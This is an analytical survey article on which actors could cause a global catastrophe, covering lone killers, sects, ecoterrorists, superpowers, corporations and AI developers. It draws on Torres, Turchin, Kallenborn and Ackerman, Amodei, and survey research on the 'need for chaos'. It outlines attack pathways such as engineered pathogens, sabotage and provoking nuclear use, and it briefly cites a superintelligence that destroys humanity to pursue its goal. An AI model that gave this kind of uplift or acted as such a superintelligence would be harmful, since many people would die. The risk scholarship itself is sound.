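# Who could cause a global catastrophe: superpowers, corporations, lone actors and safety communities

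## The actors, and how they have been classified

A global catastrophe is an event that kills or gravely harms people on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Some possible causes are natural, such as a supervolcano eruption or a large asteroid impact, but many others require people to act, for example by building weapons, altering a virus or burning fuel. Since about 2016, researchers have produced a small literature on who might cause such a catastrophe. The candidates range from lone killers and religious sects to governments, companies and the people who work to prevent catastrophe.

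The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), and later writers have defined it differently. Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020) includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a lasting dystopia in which civilisation survives in a form with little or no value. The US Congress chose a narrower meaning when it wrote the term into law in December 2022. The statute, in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, counts only human extinction as existential and uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale. Philosophers still disagree about the wider notion, and Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. The definition affects which actors could cause an existential catastrophe,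 because a permanent worldwide tyranny would qualify under Ord's definition but not under the statute, and a government is far more likely to cause a tyranny than an extinction.

Most surveys of these dangers classify them by hazard, not by actor. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers six hazards: artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The Global Challenges Foundation arranged its 2026 report much the same way, with headings that include catastrophic climate change and asteroid impact. Congress came closest to naming an actor when it ended its list of examples with "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies, but it did not specify who might cause them.

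### A tool and someone to use it

In *Agential Risks* (August 2016), the philosopher Émile Torres complained that scholars described dangerous technologies in detail but mentioned "psychopaths", "terrorists" or "malevolent governments" as if those terms needed no explanation. Torres had published a shorter version of this argument that February in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*.

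In this argument, a tool is any technology that someone could use to reach an end, and an agent is any entity able to choose its own actions. A tool destroys nothing without an agent. An engineered pandemic needs someone to engineer it, and a missile needs someone to launch it. The danger therefore comes from the pair, which Torres calls the agent-tool coupling, and studying only the tools leaves out half of it. Torres calls the other half, the danger that comes from who holds a destructive technology, agential risk. IEET (2016), the institute that publishes the journal, gave the example of a person with a gun to their head, who would want to know about the gunman as well as the gun.

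Torres compares two imaginary worlds. World X has many technologies that could each annihilate a species, but its inhabitants are compassionate and almost never violent. World Y has only one such technology, but its inhabitants are warlike. Y is more likely to destroy itself because of its inhabitants, even though X has more weapons. A second version, in *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016), also considers access to the weapons. Virtually every citizen of the first world can access its weapons, while only a quarter of the second world's population can access its single weapon. The second world is still the worse place to live if its inhabitants are psychopaths.

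Because the example makes the two populations as unlike as possible, it shows that character can outweigh the number of weapons, but not that it usually does. Torres also raises a fair objection to studying the actors at all. Human beings have changed little in 30,000 years while their technology has changed enormously, so the technology seems to be the thing to study. Torres answers on practical grounds that if the agent matters, there are more places to intervene, and police and intelligence agencies can ask which agents would want which tools. Someone who wanted to end all suffering by ending all life would look for a weapon that leaves nobody alive, while someone who wanted only to bring down industrial society might prefer a pathogen that kills part of the population and wrecks the economy.

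### Error and terror

Because peaceful people also have accidents, Torres distinguishes error, in which an agent causes a catastrophe by accident, from terror, in which the agent does so on purpose. The two differ only in intention, since an error can kill as many people as an attack. Error is the most likely cause of disaster in world X, while terror is the greatest threat in world Y.

The real examples come from laboratories. Torres cites the suggestion that the 2009 swine flu pandemic originated in a laboratory mistake in the 1970s, and a case in which a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention laboratory contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with the dangerous H5N1 bird flu. Trained staff in regulated laboratories made these mistakes. Torres worries about what would happen if hobbyists, perhaps hundreds of millions of them, handled pathogens with almost no oversight.

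In the second article, Torres uses a calculation to show how quickly the danger grows. Suppose that the Earth has 10 billion people, that 500 of them, or 0.000005 per cent, have access to a button that would destroy everything, and that each of the 500 has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that all 500 avoid the mistake is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.007, so civilisation would have a more than 99 per cent chance of ending in any one decade.

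The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation treats each person's errors as independent of everyone else's. If the chance per person were one in a thousand, the risk per decade would still be about 39 per cent. At Torres's 1 per cent, 69 people with buttons are enough to make the odds of survival even. The calculation does not depend on anyone's intentions, and Torres sees no sign that good character makes people less accident-prone. Even if nobody intended harm, the risk from error would therefore be much the same. Torres concludes that, if the technologies spread widely, error could become a greater threat than terror.

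In a mixed case between the two, an agent may mean to cause a large disaster and cause a much larger one. Torres calls this pressing a "catastrophe button" and gives the example of a state that hopes to win power with nuclear missiles. Its leaders would have to know, without any test, how many missiles would force other governments to submit without also causing a nuclear winter, the long cooling and crop failure that could follow from the smoke of burning cities. A doomsday sect could also release its pathogen by accident, before the day it had planned.

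### The doomsday button

Torres imagines a world in which every citizen has a doomsday button within reach, and asks who would press one on purpose. Money, skill and opportunity no longer matter in this thought experiment, so actors differ only in whether they want to cause a global catastrophe.

Torres holds that an agent must be both suicidal and omnicidal to cause human extinction. Suicidal here means placing no value on surviving the catastrophe, and omnicidal means wanting every other human dead. Torres reserves "true omnicide" for an act that combines the two.

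Many well-known violent actors fail this test. North Korea and al-Qaeda want to change the world and still be there afterwards. Suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots die for a group they want to survive. In an example from the later article, the Irish Republican Army wanted to reclaim Northern Ireland, which it could not have done by annihilating humanity. Most terrorists have nationalist, separatist, Marxist or anarchist aims, all of which require people to still exist.

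The other kind of existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of prospects that Torres calls stagnation, requires a less extreme motive. Someone could try to cripple civilisation permanently without wanting to kill anyone or to die themselves.

The test has two problems. It requires the actor to be suicidal, which suits humans, who would die along with everyone else, but not a machine that could outlive them, and Torres includes machines among the suspects. The test also involves only pressing a button, which takes a moment, whereas a real attempt at extinction would require long planning, rare expertise and probably accomplices, leaving plenty of time for second thoughts. Someone who would press the button in a rage might never begin such a project. The test therefore identifies people who might want extinction but gives little indication of how many would pursue it.

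### Torres's five types

Torres names five types of agent that might deliberately bring about an existential catastrophe. The first is superintelligence, an AI system that has reached or passed human intelligence and makes its own decisions. Torres considers it the greatest long-term threat, and thinks it is more likely to destroy humanity because people are in the way of its goal than out of malice. In the standard example, a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible uses human bodies as raw material.

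Idiosyncratic actors are people or small groups with a private motive for mass destruction that fits no wider political or religious cause. Torres models this type on Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, and Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder. After a long zoning dispute, Heemeyer armoured a bulldozer and in June 2004 spent more than two hours knocking down buildings in the local town. He then killed himself, and nobody else died. Harris and Klebold represent someone who would want to kill everybody, while Heemeyer represents someone who would want to destroy civilisation but might spare the people in it. Torres suspects that the idiosyncratic type has more potential members than any other.

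Ecoterrorists would act for the sake of the biosphere. James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010, wanted people to stop having children, and Torres thinks he would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to end industrial civilisation, not the human species. Torres adds that the great majority of environmental movements have been peaceful, and that even the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose members want humanity to die out, rejects violence and coercion.

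Religious terrorists are included because some of them care more about the next life than about this one. Torres distinguishes movements that believed the world must be destroyed to be saved, such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, from groups that sought only their own deaths, such as Heaven's Gate, 39 of whose members killed themselves in 1997. Torres found no notable group that had combined the two. On a strict reading, no major sect on record has passed the doomsday-button test, so the reason for including the category is that one might appear. Torres expects environmental decline and rapid technical change to make that more likely, because apocalyptic belief tends to flourish in societies under extreme stress.

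Rogue states are last on Torres's list and fit it least well. Torres does not think they would seek extinction, since states usually fight to hold or gain territory. They are on the list because they could cause stagnation, either if a regime like North Korea's came to rule the whole world or if a demagogue seized a world government that had begun benevolently.

The evidence for these types is thin. Torres's answers ("yes", "probably") to whether Harris, Lee or Kaczynski would have pressed the button are guesses about what they would have done with a device that does not exist. Torres expects this complaint and replies that rare and anomalous cases deserve study most once a single person can do enormous damage. That is a good reason to study such people, but it provides no way to estimate how many there are.

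Torres did not regard the list as complete, and it soon changed. The second 2016 article adds negative utilitarians, who hold that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart had pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to recommend painlessly ending the human race. FJehn (2026), in *Who shapes global risk?*, draws a list of six from two papers that Torres published in 2018: apocalyptic terrorists, "misguided moral actors" such as the negative utilitarians, ecoterrorists, idiosyncratic actors, superintelligence and hostile extraterrestrials. This list no longer includes states, a natural result of asking who would press the button, although only states now have one.

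### Turchin's map

Alexey Turchin, who writes on existential risk ("x-risk"), had already taken the opposite approach in *The map of agents which may create x-risks* (2016). He started from Torres's five types and tried to chart every possible agent and its reasons. The map has four important additions.

Turchin's list includes superpowers, states able to do worldwide damage on their own, because they created most of the global risks of the twentieth century. During the Cold War there were two, the United States and the Soviet Union. The list also includes corporations because by 2016 they were already at the forefront of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Torres's test excluded both groups because neither wants everybody dead, but Turchin includes them because of their record and capacities.

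Turchin also adds what he calls pseudo-rational agents. Some would build a doomsday weapon to blackmail the world, possibly for the sake of good values, while others would risk civilisation for private benefit, as a scientist might with a dangerous experiment. Turchin does not define the term further, but both sorts choose a means to a goal and risk everyone else's life if their reasoning is wrong. The blackmailer is hard to classify as a case of either error or terror, because the threat works only if the weapon can really go off, yet the person making it hopes it never will.

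The most surprising addition is the community that tries to prevent existential catastrophe. Turchin warns that its members could do harm by failing to prevent an obvious risk, using a smaller catastrophe to prevent a larger one, or thinking up new dangers that give terrorists ideas, but gives no example of any of these.

Turchin then colours the agents according to whether the motive and the means exist yet:

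- Red marks agents that exist and already have the technology to destroy humanity. The examples are superpowers and "arrogant scientists".
- Yellow marks agents that exist and are willing to end the world but lack the technology. The examples are the Islamic State and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement.
- Green marks agents that do not exist but could, because a consistent set of values would lead to them, as with the doomsday blackmailer.
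- Blue marks agents that will be dangerous only once much more powerful technologies arrive, such as AI hackers and children who experiment with biology at home.

Many types of actor fit none of the four categories, and Turchin left them white. The colours are still useful because they separate present dangers from hypothetical ones, which Torres's list does not do. Some placements are doubtful, though. Turchin classes both yellow examples, the extinction movement and the Islamic State, as willing to cause a global catastrophe, but Torres denies that either is. The extinction movement rejects violence, and Torres argues in the second article that the Islamic State would defeat its own hope of Muslim rule over the Middle East if it used weapons of total destruction.

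The map also includes a prediction about who will be able to end the world at each stage. At first no agent can. Then superpowers can, followed by smaller and smaller agents as the technology spreads, until millions of people have biotechnology laboratories at home. In the end a single agent remains, a superintelligent AI. Turchin offers little evidence for the middle of this sequence (a headline about a fourteen-year-old who built a nuclear reactor), but the reasoning resembles Torres's calculation about the 500 buttons. Turchin argues that when enough people hold a dangerous technology, only their number matters, not their exact motives. This is hard to reconcile with a map of motives and with the lesson of the two worlds. Bostrom later stated the same fear about cheap and widely available weapons more formally in his vulnerable world hypothesis.

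Turchin proposes having fewer such agents and making those that remain more moral and more intelligent. One reader of the post objected that this could lead to a single world government, which would end the competition between countries that lets people see which policies fail. A commenter replied that this was a risk, but that nation states at war with one another are a risk too, and did not claim to know which was worse.

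### Sorting by goal

Seven years after the first paper, Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, proposed a different way to divide the field. The earlier work had asked who the agents were and what moved them. The revision asks what they are trying to bring about, and gives four possible goals:

1. killing a large portion of the human population;
2. destroying civilisation;
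3. setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war;
4. causing human extinction.

An agent may have more than one of these, though many have just one as their ultimate aim. Torres regards goals as largely independent of motives, and the earlier examples support this. Kaczynski and the Gaia Liberation Front, a group that calls humankind a cancer on the planet in its manifesto, both acted on behalf of nature, but Kaczynski wanted to end civilisation, while the group wants humans to go extinct. The benevolent world-destroyer in Smart's argument would share the group's goal for a different reason.

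The new division also covers mass killers who did not seek to end all human life. CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk* reports that the examples given at the conference where Torres presented the work included Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The doomsday-button test would have excluded all three, but under the new division they come closest to the first of the four goals.

An actor's goals limit its choice of weapon. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of the enlightened. Its members needed a habitable planet, which ruled out any method that would leave the Earth barren.

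Kallenborn and Ackerman, who study terrorism, classify the same actors by belief and by method. Among 8 billion people, they reason, a few will want to end the world for almost any reason, so individual motives are too varied to list. A group is more likely to succeed than a lone person, but its members must share a belief, which leaves three plausible candidates: the conviction that a corrupt world must perish to make way for a better one, extreme environmentalism, and strong negative utilitarianism. A group might attack humanity directly, provoke others into doing so, sabotage a measure that was preventing some other catastrophe, or do enough damage to leave governments unable or unwilling to deal with such dangers. Sabotage of this sort may require only modest abilities, so more actors could attempt it, but it would end in disaster only under very particular circumstances.

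All of these classifications except Turchin's focus on people who want something terrible. FJehn objects that such people mostly lack the means to cause a catastrophe, while institutions that do not want one are already building those means. In 2023, Torres addresses part of this objection by also asking who would bear most responsibility if a global catastrophe had happened. Torres cites the researcher Luke Kemp, who answers that a few powerful institutions produce most of the danger, and proposes combining the two approaches.

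The table classifies three actors under each of the main schemes. An AGI developer here means a company whose stated aim is to build AGI. Turchin's post does not assign a colour to corporations. The entries for the 2023 scheme apply Torres's four goals to actors that the scheme's published summary does not discuss.

| Scheme | Apocalyptic cult | Nuclear superpower | AGI developer | What the scheme misses |
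|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torres, 2016: five types | Religious terrorist | No type of its own unless it counts as a rogue state; could press a "catastrophe button" | No type of its own; enters through error, or if its programmers deliberately made a hostile AI | Powerful actors with no wish for catastrophe |
| Turchin, 2016: motive and means | Yellow: willing, without the technology | Red: already has the technology | Among the corporations, with no stated colour | How likely any actor is to act, and whether the "willing" really are |
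| Torres, 2023: four goals | Usually an apocalyptic war; possibly extinction | None, unless its leaders seek mass killing | None | Anyone who causes a catastrophe while pursuing some other goal |

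## The case for fearing individuals and small groups

Most of these classifications focus on individuals and small groups, even though they are the least powerful actors listed. The argument for fearing them is that a few people among billions want mass death, and technology keeps reducing the money, skill and number of helpers that mass killing requires. If both remain true for long enough, someone who wants to kill on that scale will be able to.

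### The argument from numbers

The British astronomer Martin Rees gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Our Final Hour* (2003). He imagined millions of people, each with a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, so that one irrational act or one mistake could kill everyone. Three years later, according to Physics Today's *Is humanity on the eve of destruction?* (2006), he told a lecture audience that a global village would have its village idiots and that just one could be too many. He added that they need not be religious fundamentalists and might instead have the mentality of an arsonist or a designer of computer viruses.

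Rees finds biology especially frightening. Nuclear weapons require large special-purpose facilities that are hard to hide. But Rees (2017) pointed out in *Curtains For Us All?* that many university and company laboratories already have the equipment for dangerous biology and use it for good purposes. In the 1970s, molecular biologists agreed at the Asilomar conference to limit their own experiments. Far more people in far more countries now do such work, often under commercial pressure, and Rees doubts that anyone could enforce rules worldwide any better than governments enforce drug or tax laws.

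Rees argues that the inability to control whom a biological weapon kills deters only people who care who dies. People often take reassurance from the idea that it stops governments and terrorists from using such weapons. His worst nightmare is an "ecology fanatic" who thinks that too many humans are ruining the planet and would be content to kill them at random. He accepts that such a person is unlikely but thinks that even one is too many.

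The first claim is hard to deny. Even if only one person in 100 million wanted mass death, that would be about 80 people in a population of 8 billion. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second claim. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe deskilling in biology, in which better tools reduce the education and experience a task requires. Hundreds of student teams enter the iGEM genetic engineering competition each year, and the winners now do work that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could do several years earlier.

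Some experts think the threat of engineered biological attacks is overblown because of stubborn technical obstacles, especially where no state is involved. Others think engineered biological threats are almost certain to appear. In a 2018 study, the US National Academies identified bottlenecks but acknowledged that people could overcome most or all of them in time.

### Motive, ability and AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, extended the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Rees had treated the desire to cause a catastrophe, which is rare, as separate from the means, which are spreading. Amodei suggests that people with more of one may tend to have less of the other. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose, and is unlikely to want to kill huge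 numbers of strangers for no benefit. A disturbed loner might want to, but lacks the skill.

Amodei presents this as a possibility, supported by reasoning rather than data. He also names exceptions, including Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician, and the biodefence researcher suspected of the 2001 anthrax letters. He fears that AI will break the link by giving loners the ability of specialists. A model could guide an average person through a long process over weeks or months and help correct mistakes, much as technical support does. According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements suggested that by mid-2025 models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. This is an estimate of uplift, the added chance of success that a tool gives someone attempting a harmful task. Controlled trials with novices would be a stronger test.

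Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against a negative correlation between skill and the motive to attack. Torres similarly observes that well-educated, technologically literate men were the largest group in the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement. Amodei replies that if an attack demands great skill, those who succeed will be skilled even if most people with the motive are not. The reply is logically sound, but it means that the record of successful attacks can neither refute nor confirm the correlation. Amodei has better evidence in crimes that unskilled people commit because they take little skill, such as school shootings. These crimes show that some unskilled people want to kill, but they don't show that many of them want to kill millions.

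Amodei thinks the best objection, which critics seldom raise, is that people able to carry out a biological attack may not do it. Such an attack could infect the attacker, makes it hard to choose victims, and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. It might also require months of patience, which most disturbed people lack. Murderers also seem to follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common afterwards, although no new technology explains the change.

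Amodei still considers this weak protection, because fashions change and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have shown great patience. He thinks an attack is unlikely as soon as the means become widely available, but with millions of people able to attempt one over several years, he sees a serious risk of an attack that causes millions of casualties. Fashion could also increase the danger, since a first biological attack might attract imitators.

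### Apocalyptic religion: Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo came closer than most groups to combining motive and means. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, became absorbed in apocalyptic literature and came to believe that the sect must set off the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. The sect turned to violence after he failed to win election to Japan's parliament. It had money, thousands of followers and trained scientists. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for making earthquakes.

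Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed. Seiichi Endo, the sect's lead biological expert (Amodei mistakenly calls him the sect's leader), had trained in virology at Kyoto University and tried to produce anthrax and Ebola. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) examines the sect's weapons work and draws on extensive interviews with key members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that one reason for the failure was that growing bacteria takes a practical feel for laboratory work, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

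The chemical programme did kill people. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts three deliberate releases of the nerve agent sarin. In March 1994, members tried to assassinate the leader of a rival sect, but their sprayer malfunctioned and contaminated its operators. In June, a release in Matsumoto killed seven people. On 20 March 1995, the sect released sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500. Other counts of the dead in Tokyo range from 12 to 14.

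On these figures, Aum had money, scientists and several years to work, but killed about 20 people with sarin and nobody with a disease. This is evidence that mass killing was much harder than the sect had expected. It is weaker evidence about the future, because Aum failed because it lacked skill, which Amodei expects AI to supply. He thinks the barrier to such attacks is already substantially lower than it was in 1995.

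It is less clear that Aum wanted a global catastrophe. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the Tokyo attack, some free and some in jail. According to FJehn's summary of his 2003 account, they expected other powers to cause a nuclear apocalypse and believed Aum would help them survive it. They hoped to help rebuild the world and to hold power in Japan. Apocalyptic talk gave their lives meaning but was not a plan to end human life.

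Kallenborn and Ackerman, by contrast, describe Aum's goal as starting an apocalyptic war. The two accounts may differ partly because followers can hold milder beliefs than their leader, and because members speaking after a notorious crime had reason to play down their aims. In both accounts the faithful survive, so Aum is a poor example of a group that sought human extinction. A world war with a few chosen survivors would still be a global catastrophe, but the evidence conflicts on whether Aum sought one.

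Justin Meggitt, a scholar of religion, extended the objection to the whole category of "apocalyptic terrorism" in a 2020 paper that FJehn also summarises, warning that the label produces false positives. Members of groups such as the Islamic State disagree about the apocalypse, and leaders use the theme to gain bargaining power, attract recruits or keep members in hard times. How much these groups talk about it changes with their fortunes.

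Opinion polls support Meggitt's caution. Torres cites a 2010 Pew poll in which 41 per cent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, and a 2012 poll in which 83 per cent of people in Afghanistan expected the Mahdi, Islam's end-times redeemer, in their lifetimes. Torres treats these figures as a reason to expect more apocalyptic movements. But if such beliefs are this common and apocalyptic violence is this rare, we can learn almost nothing about who is dangerous from the belief alone. Kallenborn and Ackerman recommend that intelligence agencies watch apocalyptic groups that have not turned to violence, though they acknowledge that this would raise difficult questions about freedom of religion and speech. If Meggitt is right, most of the groups being watched would be harmless.

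### Nature, suffering and grievance

Radical environmentalists have produced some of the most explicit calls for mass death. RISE, the group that hoped to repopulate the Earth, was based in Chicago in the 1970s, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*. The Gaia Liberation Front, known for its manifesto rather than any attack, wanted no survivors. It proposed a pandemic that would affect only humans, because it considered mass suicide impractical and thought nuclear war would damage the rest of nature.

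The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said that he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if pressing a button would make millions of people die. He came close to answering the doomsday-button question, but he met only the suicidal half of Torres's test and not the omnicidal half, because he spoke of killing millions of people rather than everyone.

Kaczynski had a destructive ideology and unusual ability, and he evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Yet his bombs killed three people, and Torres notes that he did not intend them to bring down industrial society. He hoped for a revolution, which he thought might be gradual and might not involve violence. His case supports Amodei's fear that capable people sometimes have destructive aims, but also shows that someone can want civilisation to end without attempting anything on that scale.

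In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual that had explicitly adopted the negative utilitarian case for ending life. Two years later, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. FJehn links the attack to efilism, a related belief that life brings so much suffering that it should not continue. The attack shows that someone will use violence for reasons that had previously been discussed mostly in philosophy. But it targeted a single clinic and killed only the bomber, and FJehn observes that people with such beliefs seem to have used only conventional weapons so far.

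The clearest statement of an omnicidal wish comes from a killer with a private grievance. Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine killers, wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind. He and Dylan Klebold hoped to match the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Their largest bombs failed to explode, and Torres estimates that all 488 students in the cafeteria could otherwise have died. The killers had the motive Torres looks for, but their poor skills limited the damage even within one school. A diary is better evidence than a guess about an imaginary button, though it does not show that Harris would have stuck with a project for years.

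### What surveys can measure

A few cases cannot show how common such wishes are, so political scientists have asked people directly. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, studied what they call the need for chaos, a desire to destroy the established order and begin again. They theorise that it arises when people who crave status feel shut out of it. An early version of the work had 5,157 participants in the United States and 1,336 in Denmark. The figure that attracted attention, reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *Chaos Theory*, was that 40 per cent of respondents "did not disagree" with the thought "just let them all burn" about political and social institutions. That 40 per cent includes people who neither agreed nor disagreed.

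A later study, *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, separated respondents more carefully. In December 2018 and January 2019, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom and about 1,000 each in Canada and Australia. Respondents rated seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including "I think society should be burned to the ground" and one about sometimes having an urge to destroy beautiful things. The researchers then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers and found four profiles.

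| Profile | US | UK | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low chaos: rejects nearly everything | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% |
| Rebuilders: would tear down institutions to start again | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Medium chaos: answers near the midpoint | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% |
| High chaos: agrees with nearly everything | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% |

Rebuilders and the high-chaos group together make up between 15 and 19 per cent of each sample, but they want different things. The statement closest to mass death described fantasizing about a natural disaster that kills most of humanity so that a small group can start over. Rebuilders' average response was 3.48, slightly towards disagreement, while the high-chaos group's was 6.09. Arceneaux and colleagues conclude that many of the rebuilders do not want destruction for its own sake and imagine remaking institutions without violence.

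More recent American polls give similar totals. Verasight's *About seven in ten reject the idea that American society should be torn down* (2025) found that 14 per cent of 1,000 adults agreed that American society "should be burned to the ground", 4 per cent of them strongly. MPR News (2024) reported that 22 per cent of men and 19 per cent of women agreed with letting political and social institutions burn. Born-again Christians answered much like everyone else, another reason not to treat religious belief as a warning sign.

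Agreement with these statements is weak evidence of intent. Some respondents are probably not serious, since Arceneaux and colleagues found that people in the medium-chaos profile in the United States and the United Kingdom tended to admit that they did not take surveys seriously. When an attitude is very rare, even a small share of careless or joking answers can outnumber the sincere ones. Other respondents may be expressing anger or speaking metaphorically. Someone who wants society "burned to the ground" may mean that politics is corrupt, and fantasising about a natural disaster does not imply a willingness to cause one. The statements also don't measure whether respondents would kill anybody or accept their own death.

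The totals are also far too large to be counts of would-be mass killers. Four per cent of American adults is about 10 million people. If even one in a thousand of them were working towards mass destruction, that would be 10,000 people.

However, Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, surveyed 817 German speakers and found that those with a higher need for chaos were more inclined to justify political violence and to say they would use illegal or violent means themselves. The scale may therefore help show where recruits for ordinary political violence could come from. But respondents were only stating their intentions, and Bertrams and Krispenz regard the need for chaos as a state of mind that can rise and fall, whereas an attempt at mass destruction would need a steady purpose.

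### What a small group could do

Kallenborn and Ackerman assume that some people want to cause a global catastrophe and ask how such people could do it. Their three pathways (attack, sabotage of protective measures and systemic harm) require very different levels of ability.

A few people cannot kill billions by ordinary violence, so to attack all of humanity they would need a way to greatly multiply the harm they can do. Kallenborn and Ackerman think engineered microorganisms are the only existing weapons that could plausibly let terrorists do this alone, since organisms reproduce and contagious ones spread by themselves. Even then, natural barriers and medical responses make it very hard for any disease to kill everyone. Terrorists could not obtain enough nuclear weapons, so they would have to trick states into using theirs. This would work only if political and military leaders reacted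 as the plotters hoped, probably during an existing crisis.

Sabotage takes much less ability. If an asteroid were approaching and only one mission could deflect it in time, a group that wrecked the mission could end humanity without directly harming anyone. The saboteurs might not want extinction. Environmentalists might attack a project to cool the climate because they feared its effects on nature, or nationalists might wreck a peace deal between two nuclear powers. But timing is difficult for the attacker. If someone disrupts a climate summit, leaders can hold another a few weeks later, and asteroids large enough to end humanity very rarely threaten the Earth.

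Systemic harm happens through other people's reactions to an attack, and in the following cases governments would do most of the damage. A biological attack that killed a limited number of people might lead governments to restrict research they would later need against a natural pandemic. A large attack might absorb money and attention for years, as 9/11 did in the United States, while other dangers were neglected. Governments might also overreact, for example by rushing an unsafe AI system into use against terrorists or by building a surveillance state that a dictator later took over.

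Across the three pathways, a plan usually needs either rare circumstances or extraordinary skill to succeed. Needing accomplices makes success even less likely. People join ordinary terrorist groups out of family loyalty, romantic attachment or a taste for excitement, but Kallenborn and Ackerman doubt that any of these would persuade someone to accept the destruction of the world. Only a shared ideology could do that, and few ideologies call for the world's destruction.

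Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". A direct attack would take expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist group, or even a state-backed one. In an interview for Stone's *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI* (2023), Ackerman said that some people would definitely like to destroy humanity, but that he would not lose sleep over it at present. The conclusion is a judgement rather than a measured probability, because there is no successful case to study, and Kallenborn and Ackerman call their ratings of the pathways preliminary.

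Past forecasts give some reason to trust the sceptics. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that, after Aum's attacks, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Some 25 years later, no such attack had happened. In 2017, Rees bet the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker that bioterror or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. The Spectator's *Wuhan wager* described the bet as still undecided because of Covid. Even if Rees won because the virus had escaped from a laboratory, that would be evidence of the risk from accidents in institutions rather than from people who want mass death.

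Amodei disagrees with Kallenborn and Ackerman less than their conclusions suggest. Kallenborn and Ackerman are judging the chance of extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and they have little doubt that terrorists with biological weapons could cause mass deaths. Amodei is mainly worried about an attack with millions of casualties, which would be a global catastrophe even if humanity recovered. They also make different assumptions about how much human help an attacker would need. Kallenborn and Ackerman's 2023 analysis is reassuring partly because several skilled people who share the same extreme belief are hard to find. If an AI model could do the accomplices' work, a lone person would not need to persuade anyone, and the scarcity of suitable ideologies would offer much less protection.

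## The case for fearing superpowers: the twentieth-century record

A superpower can build weapons that could kill hundreds of millions without finding people who want to end the world, because it can hire thousands of specialists with ordinary motives, such as a salary or a wish to defend their country. Turchin's *The map of agents which may create x-risks* claims that superpowers created most of the twentieth century's global risks, but gives no argument for this.

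His claim is largely right about weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union built nearly all the world's nuclear warheads, and the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme on record. The claim is weaker for climate change and ozone depletion, which companies and their customers did much to cause. It also leaves open how close the superpowers came to causing a catastrophe, which historians dispute in almost every case.

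### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set the air on fire. At a high enough temperature, nitrogen nuclei, which make up most of the air, can react with each other and release energy. If that energy made the neighbouring air hot enough to react too, the reaction could spread around the world. The physicists on the American bomb project therefore had to decide in secret whether to run a risk of human extinction.

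A nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere only if reacting nitrogen added energy to the hot air faster than electrons in the air lost it as radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent. Three Manhattan Project scientists set out the calculation in a 1946 report, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. They assumed the most dangerous plausible value wherever they lacked measurements, and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could have reached those temperatures.

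The three scientists nevertheless called for more work, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The United States had already exploded three atomic bombs in 1945, relying on earlier versions of the calculation.

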